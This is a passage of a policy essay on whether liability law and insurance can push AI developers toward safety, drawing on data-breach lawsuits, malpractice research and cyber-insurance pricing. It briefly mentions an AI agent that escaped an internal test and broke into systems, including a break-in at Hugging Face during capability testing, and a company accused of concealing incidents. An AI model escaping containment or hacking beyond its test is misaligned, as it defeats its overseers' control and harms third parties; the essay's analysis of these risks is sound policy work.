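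Florida's attorney general has asked for the most drastic remedy, a court order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Such an injunction would constrain even a developer that could easily afford damages. But a judge would have to be very confident to grant one before a trial, and would then have to decide which safeguards were good enough.

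OpenAI responded to the break-in by isolating its tests more strictly, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. It announced these steps in August, before LASST or California sued, and it had paused the release of its newest model by the time LASST filed. The company may have expected lawsuits, but it also faced public alarm and an obvious technical failure. These changes are evidence that a frontier developer will spend money on safety after a serious incident, but they are little help in judging whether liability was the reason.

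### California and Congress

California came close to giving its attorney general a more direct role. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers who spent over $100 million training a model to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first violation could have led to a $100 million penalty. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it would give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

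SB 53, the transparency law he signed a year later, is much milder because it caps fines at $1 million, and only the attorney general can collect them. Neither bill gave accident victims a new right to sue. SB 53 could still help them indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. A developer that ignored its own plan would find it harder to persuade a jury that it had been careful.

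Congress has considered bills to expand AI developers' liability and bills to limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue the developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI that professionals use, provided the developers publish enough information about it. An earlier bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230 failed in the Senate in 2023.

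Other proposals would have federal law override, or pre-empt, state law. The House voted in 2025 to stop states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, and in March 2026 his administration recommended that Congress pre-empt them. An executive order can't abolish a victim's right to sue under state tort law, but Congress can, perhaps without intending to. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law barring states from adding their own requirements for certain medical devices also blocked injured patients' lawsuits. A loosely worded federal AI law could have the same effect. None of these liability or pre-emption bills appears to have become law by late 2026.

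### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and the main exception is free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Victims don't have to prove negligence, and developers can't use their terms of service to avoid liability. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove a defect or its effects, the court can presume them, although the developer can try to rebut the presumption. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the developer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm.

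The directive removes many of the obstacles that families suing chatbot companies face in America, and it covers medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury. It wouldn't help the bookings company, because businesses can't claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover an agent that escapes from an internal test, because the agent hasn't reached the market.

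A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to the bookings company. It covered claims based on fault, including those by businesses. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases presumed that a developer's fault had caused the system's harmful behavior. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by an escaped agent must therefore rely on each country's ordinary negligence law.

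## Whether data breach lawsuits improved security

American courts have applied ordinary tort law to companies that lose other people's data for two decades. Data breach victims faced many of the obstacles that the hypothetical bookings company would face, and researchers have had time to measure how companies responded.

### From a break-in to class actions

In April 2002, a hacker broke into a California state data center that held payroll records for about 265,000 employees. The state took about a month to notice and another two weeks to tell the employees. State legislators were among the victims, and that summer they passed SB 1386, the first American law requiring organizations to tell people when an intruder has probably taken their personal data.

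SB 1386 took effect in July 2003. Customers could sue a company that failed to disclose a breach, with no cap on damages, according to Murciano-Goroff's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (2019). The law didn't make companies liable for weak security, but when a company wrote to thousands of people to say it had lost their Social Security numbers, they all became potential clients for lawyers. Lawyers brought class actions, in which a few victims sue on behalf of everyone affected, usually claiming negligence or breach of contract. They now race to file first once a company announces a breach, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Finds Public Disclosure Required for Standing in Data Breach Case* (2025).

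Other states began passing breach notification laws like California's in 2005, after the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals had obtained records on about 163,000 people. All fifty had one by 2018.

Sending notification letters costs a company less than dealing with what follows. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, estimated in 2015 that a breached company spent an average of $170,000 on notification and $1.07 million on legal costs and other responses, such as help desks and credit monitoring. Lawsuits account for only some of the larger figure, but a company deciding how much to spend on security would still worry more about these later costs than about the letters.

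### Why victims often lost

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury or is about to, a requirement called standing. Someone whose data is stolen may not suffer fraud for years, if ever.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that 6,332 of the people a credit bureau had wrongly marked as possible terrorists had no standing to claim damages, because the bureau hadn't sent their files to anyone. The same year, a federal appeals court in New York held that the risk of identity theft can be enough for standing in some cases, but not in the case of Devonne McMorris, whose employer had accidentally emailed her personal data to colleagues. Akin Gump's *Second Circuit Weighs In on Article III Standing in Data Breach Lawsuits* quotes the lower court's view that plaintiffs can't "manufacture standing" by harming themselves out of fear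 of future harm.

That reasoning leaves out the money people spend protecting themselves after a breach. If 100,000 people each spend $50, the breach has cost them $5 million. A company that never has to pay that $5 million has less reason to prevent the next breach.

In October 2025, another federal appeals court let some victims of a breach continue their lawsuit but required evidence of public disclosure or imminent misuse. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the remaining plaintiffs must still prove that the information found on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data, came from this breach rather than another.

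Victims may be unable to prove which company's breach led to a fraud. Suppose five companies have each lost the same woman's Social Security number, and a thief uses it to open a credit card. Without other evidence, each company is 20% likely to be the source. She has to show that the company she sues was more likely than not responsible, so she would lose against all five, even if the number certainly came from one of them.

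Victims who can prove fraud often have little to claim. Identity thieves took an average of $6,383 per victim in 2005, but the victim lost only $422 of that, according to survey figures in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). Banks, card companies and merchants bore most of the rest, but their losses are hard to recover in court because they are purely financial.

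On his blog TeachPrivacy, privacy law professor Daniel Solove compares a data breach to a burst dam. He writes that a company has to pay when its dam floods a town, but courts often find no harm when a company loses data on more people than live in any town.

In *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti examined more than 230 federal lawsuits from 2000 to 2010. They found that the odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times as high when people had suffered financial harm. For example, if a breach without such harm had a 5% chance of leading to a lawsuit, a breach with it would have about a 16% chance. Defendants also settled 30% more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss.

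The odds of a lawsuit were six times lower when the company offered free credit monitoring. Companies that offer it may differ in other ways, so the offer may not explain the whole gap. Offering the monitoring is cheap because few people accept it. After the ChoicePoint breach, fewer than 10% of the victims used it. A company can therefore reduce its chance of being sued without improving its security.

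### What Equifax paid

In 2017, hackers stole personal data on about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit bureau. They got in through a flaw in its web software, roughly two months after a fix had become available. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with victims, states and federal regulators, or about $3.91 per person affected.

The class action's share was $380.5 million, or $2.59 per person, and $77.5 million of that went to the victims' lawyers. People who already had credit monitoring could ask for $125 in cash instead, but the settlement set aside only $31 million for these payments. That was enough to pay 248,000 people in full, about one victim in 600.

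Whether $3.91 per person was too little depends on how much harm the breach did. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari 2023) cites an estimate that identity theft cost consumers an average of $1,300 per incident in 2014. At that average, $575 million would cover 442,000 incidents, so Equifax paid less than the harm if the breach led to identity theft for more than 0.3% of the people affected. Nobody knows whether it did. In 2020, American prosecutors charged four members of China's military with the hack. If they wanted the data for spying, there may have been few fraud victims to compensate, and a class action can't measure the damage to national security.

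The settlement also required Equifax to spend at least $1 billion over five years on data security and related technology. This could improve security even if the payments to victims were too small to deter anyone. But Equifax had already begun an expensive overhaul of its systems, so it is unclear how much of the $1 billion it would have spent anyway.

Breaches at other companies had very different costs per person. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million for a breach of over 47 million customer records, or about $3.80 per record. A year later its quarterly profits were up 47%. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees, or about $160 for each of its 163,000 victims. Three cases are too few to establish that larger breaches generally cost less per person, but if they do, a company that doubles the data it holds won't double its expected costs, and liability will do little to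 discourage it from collecting more.

California has since tried to solve the problem of proving harm by letting some victims claim damages without proving a loss. Since 2020, residents have been able to claim damages, originally between $100 and $750, if a company's failure to take reasonable security measures lets someone steal certain kinds of unencrypted data. Even at $100 each, a breach affecting a million Californians would cost $100 million, a much stronger deterrent than the Equifax settlement.

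### Did notification laws make data safer?

The states adopted their notification laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft adopted the laws sooner. Joe Simitian, a co-author of California's law, listed a spelling error among the reasons it passed.

Researchers counted identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all fifty states for each half-year from 2002 to 2009. After allowing for national trends and lasting differences between states, they found that a breach notification law reduced identity theft by 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an earlier draft of the study, which used data up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%.

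The 5.7% reduction may understate the laws' effect because it is measured against all identity theft, including theft that began with a stolen wallet. Surveys the researchers cite suggest that companies were the source of a quarter to a third of the cases with a known cause. If the laws affected only those cases, the reduction among them was roughly a fifth.

But this doesn't show that companies improved their security, because people who receive a notification can also protect themselves by closing accounts or freezing their credit. The effect was clearest about a year after a law came into force, and the researchers couldn't detect it reliably after 18 months. They suggest that consumers were briefly more careful and then started ignoring the letters. If companies had made lasting improvements to their security, the effect would probably have continued.

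*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after the laws passed. However, these laws also reveal breaches that companies would otherwise have hidden, so the increase in reporting could have concealed a real improvement.

Murciano-Goroff avoided this problem by checking what companies did. He used archived websites to measure the age of the server software at 213,810 companies, and showed that companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach. He then compared companies based in California with those elsewhere, before and after SB 1386. The law led Californian companies to use software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer. One of his estimates is a difference of about ten days, on software that was typically more than a year and a half old. Companies with the most popular websites improved by about a month.

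He calls the effect modest, though his estimate may be too low, because companies in other states also had to notify Californian customers and so had some of the same incentives. But it is good evidence that the first notification law didn't transform ordinary security practices. Equifax failed to install an available security fix fifteen years after California passed the law.

*Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that companies became more likely to increase their investment in cybersecurity after states passed the laws. But extra spending may not improve security much. Research on hospitals, described in Roddel's *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows* (2018), found that those using more security systems didn't have fewer breaches. Some of the money goes toward repairing a company's image instead. *Understanding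 the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* (2019) found that a breach was associated with a 64% increase in a hospital's yearly advertising spending, but the study included only 72 breached hospitals, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

Notification laws were supposed to work partly by driving customers away from careless companies. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, found no fall in revenue at 302 stores of an American retailer after it disclosed a large breach. If customers rarely leave, the threat of paying damages matters more.

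### Separating damages from disclosure

The effects of disclosure and damages are hard to separate because most victims can't sue over a breach they never hear about. One way to separate them is to compare notification laws that give victims a right to sue with those that don't.

Romanosky and colleagues classed eleven states' laws as strict, partly because they gave victims a right to sue, and found that these laws reduced identity theft no more than other states' laws did. This is only weak evidence that lawsuits are ineffective, because the strict laws also covered more organizations and required notification in more cases, and victims in other states could still sue for negligence.

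In *Fool Me Twice?*, Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019) reported a more encouraging result. They followed organizations that had suffered a breach between 2005 and 2016, and recorded whether each state gave victims a right to sue as a separate variable from its notification rules. Policies that made a breach more expensive reduced later breaches by up to 50%, depending on the policy. That figure is the top of a range, and it can't be attributed to lawsuits alone because the policies studied also included exemptions from notification.

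Their data also included only breaches that had become public. If harsher penalties persuade companies to hide breaches, the number of reported breaches will fall even if security stays the same. In 2016, Uber paid hackers $100,000 to keep quiet about a breach affecting 57 million riders and drivers, and disclosed it only a year later. According to Murciano-Goroff, the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) found that laws with a cap on civil penalties reduced identity theft more than laws without one. He suggests that companies facing a limited penalty may tell their customers sooner.

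However, *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* found that companies in states with stricter laws increased their cyber-related investment. Stricter laws might therefore increase both spending on security and the temptation to hide failures.

None of these studies compares breached companies that paid damages with similar breached companies that didn't. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti come closest, but they studied which companies victims sued, not how those companies' security changed afterwards. The evidence supports a modest benefit from notification laws but doesn't show whether damages added to it. Most victims could recover only small sums, which is a good reason to doubt that damages added much.

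### Evidence from medicine

Doctors have faced negligence lawsuits for much longer, over injuries that are usually easier to prove than identity theft. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Hospital safety gradually worsened in those states compared with others, which suggests that the threat of larger damages had been preventing some injuries.

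In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the American military, where active-duty patients can't sue over negligent care at a military hospital but their family members can. They found that hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020 and concluded that most had found no significant link between a higher risk of liability and better care.

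Malpractice lawsuits can be a weak deterrent even when a patient has an obvious injury. A study of New York hospitals in 1984 found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Insurers also tend to base doctors' premiums on their specialty and location, so a careful surgeon may pay about as much as a careless one.

### Which problems AI victims would share

People harmed by AI would avoid the standing problem if they were physically injured or their property was damaged. The sums could also be much larger. Regulators value a life at $10 million, so the harm from 58 deaths would exceed Equifax's entire $575 million settlement. A lawyer might take a single wrongful death case, whereas a $4 claim is worth bringing only as part of a class action.

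Schwarcz and Wolff point out that physical accidents are also harder to hide than, for example, an AI agent transferring money incorrectly. It is usually clear which car crashed, whereas a victim of AI-written malware might not know which of several developers' AIs wrote it, like the woman whose number was lost by five companies. The chatbot deaths fall in between because their cause is disputed.

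Some AI harms would be almost identical to data breaches. If a developer leaked millions of private chatbot conversations, its users would have the same trouble as data breach victims in proving that the leak had hurt them. Purely financial losses would also remain hard to recover.

The standing rules matter most for catastrophic risk. A developer that tests a dangerous model carelessly may expose millions of people to a small chance of death. If nothing goes wrong, those people are much like the 6,332 people whose false terrorism alerts never left the credit bureau, and a federal court would probably refuse to award them damages. Weil's punitive damages would apply only after somebody suffered a smaller injury.

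AI developers have the same incentive to conceal failures. Larger damages could make them more reluctant to disclose incidents like those that California accuses OpenAI of keeping from the public. SB 1386 offers a partial solution, because it let victims sue over failure to disclose. A similar rule for AI incidents would make concealment more expensive, even where victims couldn't prove that the developer had been careless.

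## Whether insurers can price how careful a company is

Many companies bought cyber insurance to cover the cost of data breach lawsuits. When the Department of Homeland Security consulted experts about the market in October 2012, officials and businesses expected insurers to learn from past claims which security tools worked, and to give discounts to customers that used them, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. Companies would improve their security to get cheaper insurance, just as homeowners install smoke detectors. Insurers could update their policies every year, much faster than a government could change its regulations.

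According to a book summary by getAbstract, AIG began covering internet businesses in 1997 for as little as $2,500 a year, with a 25% discount for companies certified by the National Computer Security Association. A discount like this improves security only if the insurer can tell which companies are careful.

### How insurers set their prices

Insurers that sell in the ordinary American market have to file their policies and pricing formulas with state regulators. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. Many insurers had very little to base their prices on. One reported receiving no claims in three years. Another estimated how cyber losses would grow from ten years of data on fiduciary liability, which covers people who manage things like pension plans. Others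 copied their competitors, which Romanosky and colleagues described in a presentation as "using someone else's guess."

Insurance professionals told the researchers that it is normal for insurers to copy a competitor's prices. This makes sense if the competitor has good data, but only a few of the insurers were confident enough in their own experience to base prices on it.

Insurers assessed applicants mostly through questionnaires. The researchers found 34 different ones, with a median of 26 questions. Insurers asked a lot about the data a company held, such as medical records or card numbers, and much less about its computer systems. Many asked whether the company had a security policy, but not what the policy said. Only one asked how much the company spent on security.

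The simplest pricing formulas charged every customer the same. One insurer estimated that a small business had a 0.20% chance each year of a computer attack costing $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It kept 35% of the premium for itself, so it charged $153. A careful business paid no less under this formula, but an insurer can hardly afford to inspect a customer's computers for a $153 premium.

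More elaborate formulas multiplied a base rate for the company's size by several factors. The researchers' slides include enough of these factors to work out a premium for a healthcare company with $200 million of assets that wants up to $10 million of cover. The factors may come from different insurers, so the premium is an illustration rather than a real quote.

| Step | Factor | Yearly premium |
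|---|---|---|
| Base rate for the company's size | – | $7,000 |
| Up to $10 million of cover | × 4.786 | $33,502 |
| Healthcare | × 1.20 | $40,202 |
| If it has a security policy and reviews it every year | × 0.80 to 0.90 | $32,162 to $36,182 |
| If it has no security policy | × 1.10 to 1.20 | $44,223 to $48,243 |

The company saves between $8,000 and $16,000 a year by having a security policy. Careful companies could save more than this under real formulas, because some had separate factors for things like security infrastructure and payment card controls. If a formula had four such factors, each ranging from 0.8 to 1.2, a company with the best rating on all four would pay about a fifth as much as one with the worst.

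Schwarcz and Wolff write that most insurers simply base their prices on revenue and industry. But of the 69 pricing formulas from insurers' filings that Romanosky and colleagues examined, 39 adjusted the premium for the applicant's answers about security, 19 used flat rates, and 11 used only standard factors such as size and industry. These counts don't show how many companies bought insurance under each formula. Insurers can also avoid filing their prices by selling in the surplus lines market, which mostly handles large or unusual risks.

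### A discount for the right answer

A bigger problem is that insurers gave these discounts based on what a company wrote on a form. A company can truthfully say that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. It can say that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but forget to turn it on for some old accounts.

Suppose an insurer offers a discount to any company that says it has taken the $2 million precaution from the earlier example, but 40% of the companies that say so haven't. Expected claims across everyone who gets the discount average $7 million, so the insurer can cut the usual $10 million premium by only $3 million. A company that takes the precaution gains $1 million after paying for it, while a company that lies gains the full $3 million. The main reason to be honest is that the insurer might refuse a claim if it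 discovers the lie.

Insurers could check the answers, but most policies didn't bring in enough money to pay for the checks. Romanosky and colleagues put the average premium between $10,000 and $25,000. If a thorough test of a company's network cost $20,000, it would use up most or all of the premium before the insurer paid any claims.

Checks have since become cheaper. Trout writes that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and get information from the cloud companies that host them. A scan might well have found the outdated web software that let hackers into Equifax. But many insurers still rely on questionnaires, as Schwarcz and Wolff noted. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify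 customers' security.

### The missing data

Insurers lacked good records of attacks, which made it harder to know what to ask companies. State laws required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so companies often kept quiet about ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) and espionage. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, this is why most early cyber policies covered only data breaches.

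Even a complete list of attacks wouldn't be enough to set a fair discount. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97% had no access controls, which limit who can use or change an AI system. An insurer can't tell from this how much access controls reduce the risk of a breach without knowing how many of the other companies had them.

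If half of the companies without a breach also lacked controls, about 22% of companies without controls had a breach, compared with 1% of companies with them. An insurer could then offer a very large discount for having controls. But if 97% of the companies without a breach lacked controls, the breach rate was 13% with or without controls, and no discount would be justified.

Insurers are well placed to compare customers who were attacked with those who weren't, because they have information on both. But they often don't know which safeguards a customer was actually using when it was attacked, partly because the lawyers who oversee investigations may not want a record of it.

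The 2022 federal reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), should give insurers a better idea of how common each kind of attack is. As of October 2025, when Schwarcz and Wolff wrote about it, mandatory reporting was due to begin in 2026. The reports will be less useful for setting discounts unless someone also finds out what precautions were taken by organizations that didn't report attacks.

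### The jump in claims

In the late 2010s, cyber insurance looked very profitable. American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4% in 2017, down from previous years, according to Trout. Results were fairly steady even in the surplus lines market, where only about 5% of insurers had loss ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017.

Trout takes this as evidence that insurers were pricing the risk fairly well overall. But he also says that insurers usually aim for a loss ratio between 40% and 60%, and that a lower ratio suggests they are charging too much. At 32.4%, customers were paying about $3.09 in premiums for every dollar of claims. An insurer can make money at those prices without understanding the risk well. The low ratio in the year of the $3 billion NotPetya attack isn't strong evidence of good pricing either, since American cyber premiums came to only about $2 billion a year and most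 of that loss must have fallen on other policies or on insurers abroad.

Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, even as total premiums grew. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023) puts the American market, excluding surplus lines, at $4.6 billion in 2021, more than double its size in 2019. Claims must therefore have grown even faster than premiums.

Schwarcz and Wolff write that a huge increase in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums to keep up. In their view, this showed how little insurers understood the risk.

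Trout blames the losses on the pandemic. Companies suddenly sent their employees to work from home, which created weaknesses that their IT departments weren't ready for. Criminals also took advantage of people's fear and their dependence on official announcements, which were easy to fake. In Trout's view, insurers failed to foresee a pandemic, but so did nearly every other institution. He adds that loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels.

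Both explanations could be right, because working from home may have made ransomware attacks easier. The timing slightly favors Schwarcz and Wolff's explanation, since lockdowns that began in 2020 can't explain a rise in ransomware claims in 2019. But the pandemic could easily have made an existing problem much worse.

The recovery is weak evidence for either side, because insurers can lower their loss ratios just by raising prices. The later fall in premiums fits Trout's explanation better. But premiums could also have fallen because companies improved their defenses, or because insurers were competing harder for customers.

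The disagreement matters for AI because pandemics are rare, but criminals could change their methods at any time. If ransomware was the main cause, insurers should expect more surprises like it, and AI may change even faster. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. They conclude that the usual approach of selling limited cover and waiting for claims data will not work. Trout's view on this is now close to Schwarcz and Wolff's.

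Cyber insurance has remained profitable since the recovery. A faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, but early reports suggested it hadn't raised premiums much. In January 2026, Trout described the industry's overall loss ratios as well controlled.

### How insurers can profit from careless customers

Trout concedes that a good overall loss ratio is weak evidence that each customer pays the right price. Suppose an insurer covers 100 of the invented companies, and half of them take the $2 million precaution. It expects to pay $750 million a year in claims. It can't tell which companies are careful, so it charges each one $15 million and has a good loss ratio of 50%.

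The careful companies soon notice that they are spending $2 million for nothing and drop the precaution. Claims rise to $1 billion and the loss ratio to 67%. The insurer then raises its premium to $20 million, which brings the ratio back to 50%. Its finances look as healthy as before, but its customers now cause ten accidents a year instead of seven or eight.

A rival insurer could profit by finding out which companies were careful. It could offer the 50 careful companies insurance for $10 million each, with the same loss ratio of 50%. Even if it spent $1 million inspecting each company, it would have $4 million left per customer after paying claims. So competition should reward careful companies when premiums are large and inspections are fairly cheap. A typical cyber premium is far too small to pay for a good inspection, which may explain cyber insurers' poor record better than incompetence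 does.

### Whether crude premiums limit activity

Trout replied to Schwarcz and Wolff that even crude premiums limit activity. The hypothetical company would pay twice as much for two operations as for one, although taking the precaution would still not lower its premium.

Whether this makes the public safer depends on what the company would have done without insurance. The table compares a company whose founders know that the risk of a $100 million accident is 10% a year with one whose founders think it is only 2%. Each has one operation and could open a second, which would earn $4 million a year. The insured companies have to buy insurance, which costs $10 million for each operation.

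| Founders' estimate of the risk | Insured? | Takes the precaution? | Opens the second operation? | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | No | Yes | No | $5 million |
| 10% (correct) | Yes | No | No | $10 million |
| 2% (too low) | No | No | Yes | $20 million |
| 2% (too low) | Yes | No | No | $10 million |

Insurance doubles the harm from the company that understands the risk, because it removes the reason to take the precaution, but halves the harm from the overconfident company, because the premium makes the second operation too expensive. Trout's reply therefore works if AI developers seriously underestimate the danger, which he thinks is likely. If they already understand the danger and can afford to pay damages, crude premiums increase the harm.

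It also works only if the premium rises in proportion to the company's activity. In the slides' price table, a company with $400 million of assets has a base rate only 21% higher than a company with $200 million. A company with at least $75 billion of assets pays nine times as much as one with $100 million, although it is at least 750 times as large. If the second operation raised the overconfident company's premium by only 21%, or $2.1 million, the company would open it, and the expected harm would go back up to $20 million.

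Prices like these may make sense for an insurer, because larger companies may have fewer losses for their size and the insurer doesn't have to pay more than the policy limit. But these prices wouldn't do much to slow a fast-growing AI developer.

Trout and colleagues suggest a more precise measure, which insurers could get by working with AI model providers to track how much each customer uses their models. This might work well for a business whose AI agents handle refunds or write software, because the insurer could charge more as the agents did more. It would be less useful for insuring frontier developers, because they would have to report their own internal use.

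### Is AI easier to test?

Trout thinks the lack of data on AI accidents is less of a problem than it sounds, because insurers can cheaply test AI systems by red-teaming them, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. An insurer can try thousands of ways to trick a chatbot into revealing private information, but it can't test a nuclear reactor by causing a meltdown.

The cost of testing should also be a smaller obstacle for frontier developers than it was in cyber insurance. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a policy covering a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI losses might cost 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber policies usually cost 0.05% to 0.5%. At Trout's estimated rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, so an insurer could easily afford $1 million of tests.

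Some insurers already cover a kind of AI failure that is easy to measure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Munich Re has insured companies since 2018 against model drift, where a model performs worse as the world becomes less like its training data. Suppose a factory uses a model that misses 2% of faulty parts, and an insurer promises to pay if it misses more than 3%. The insurer can test the model on thousands of parts before setting a price. But Schwarcz and Wolff point out that such guarantees don't cover the harms many supporters of AI liability have in mind.

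Testing is much less informative about rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a mistake, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. For a model that customers use a million times a day, that could mean nearly 1,000 failures a day. That rate might be acceptable if a failure means getting a refund wrong, but not if it could mean helping somebody make a biological weapon.

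Tests of dangerous abilities can themselves be dangerous, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. An insurer that asked for more such tests would need to be sure the developer could contain them.

There are too few frontier AI developers for an insurer to learn from accident records whether the companies that did well in its tests had fewer accidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a precaution cuts the yearly risk of an accident from 10% to 5%, using the usual statistical standard, an insurer would need about 430 company-years of records with the precaution and another 430 without it. A cyber insurer with 1,000 customers might collect that much in a year, but an insurer with five AI developers would need more than 170 years.

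Nuclear insurers have had to judge safety with few accidents to learn from. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the country's commercial reactors, inspects each site and can charge more for those with worse ratings. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings agree to some extent with reports by the federal nuclear regulator and with a largely private safety index that the industry keeps. This is the best evidence that an insurer can price an individual company's care when accidents are rare. However, agreement with other inspectors doesn't show that sites with better ratings have fewer serious accidents. Reactors also change little between inspections, whereas an AI developer may have replaced its best model before its policy comes up for renewal.

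### What AI premiums reward so far

AI insurers could simplify this testing by using standards. AIUC, Trout's employer, has written one, AIUC-1, for AI agents. An auditor checks whether a company meets a standard like this, and the insurer can then refuse to cover companies that fail or charge less to those that pass. This is better than a questionnaire because someone outside the company checks the answers. But a certificate gives a company no reason to do better than the standard requires. AIG also offered something similar in 1997, when it gave companies with a certificate a 25% discount.

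Trout and colleagues want insurers to go further and use test scores to set prices, so that a company with a safer system would pay less than competitors that had also met the standard. Their report has more than 30 authors, including Romanosky, who had documented how much cyber insurers were guessing, and employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Not all of them endorse every claim in it. The report recommends a way of pricing AI insurance, so it isn't evidence that safer companies already pay less.

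Most AI insurance probably doesn't work this way yet. Trout and colleagues estimate that as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent cover, meaning policies might pay for AI losses because they neither mention nor exclude them. A company is unlikely to get a discount for safer agents if its insurer hasn't priced the risk from agents.

Insurers that sell specialized AI policies may be better at pricing how careful a company is. Leung and colleagues looked at 26 AI-related insurance products, traditional policies and exclusions, but they recorded what insurers say they cover, not what they charge. A company's test results could affect whether an insurer accepts it, its premium, or both. Only changes in the premium would reward the company for becoming safer after the insurer has accepted it.

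For now, many insurers seem to know little about how their customers use AI. CSIS writes that they can't see which models a customer runs or whether its claimed safety measures exist. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that insurers also lack reliable data on AI incidents. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. In another survey they cite, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different companies, so some of the underwriters may have been right about their own customers.

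## Whether insurers' demands reduce harm or only lawsuits

An insurer that can't work out a fair discount for a safeguard can refuse to cover companies without it. Cyber insurers relied more on this approach after the ransomware losses of 2019 and 2020. Trout writes that they have come to agree on certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an intruder.

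Both make sense against ransomware. A stolen password is much less useful to an attacker who also needs the employee's phone, and endpoint software may catch an intruder before he locks any files. But insurers seem to have had little claims data to guide them. An underwriter interviewed for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) said that heavy losses in 2020 had led the company to overhaul its approach to ransomware, but "from my understanding and not from real data."

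Trout treats insurers' consensus on requirements as evidence that they can find lasting defenses. That may be right, but insurers could also have copied each other's requirements, as they copied each other's prices when they knew little about the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff write that insurers often lack good evidence about which required controls work best.

Insurers also need to check that companies meet their requirements. External scans let an insurer spot new weaknesses before the next annual questionnaire, but they are less useful for checking controls inside a company. A scan may show that a login page asks for a second proof of identity, but it probably won't show that three former administrators still have accounts that skip this step. Data from cloud providers can fill some of these gaps, but an insurer still needs the questionnaire for things like staff training.

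### Do the required controls prevent attacks?

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers may well have sped up adoption, but it is hard to say by how much, because companies also had their own reasons to fear attackers.

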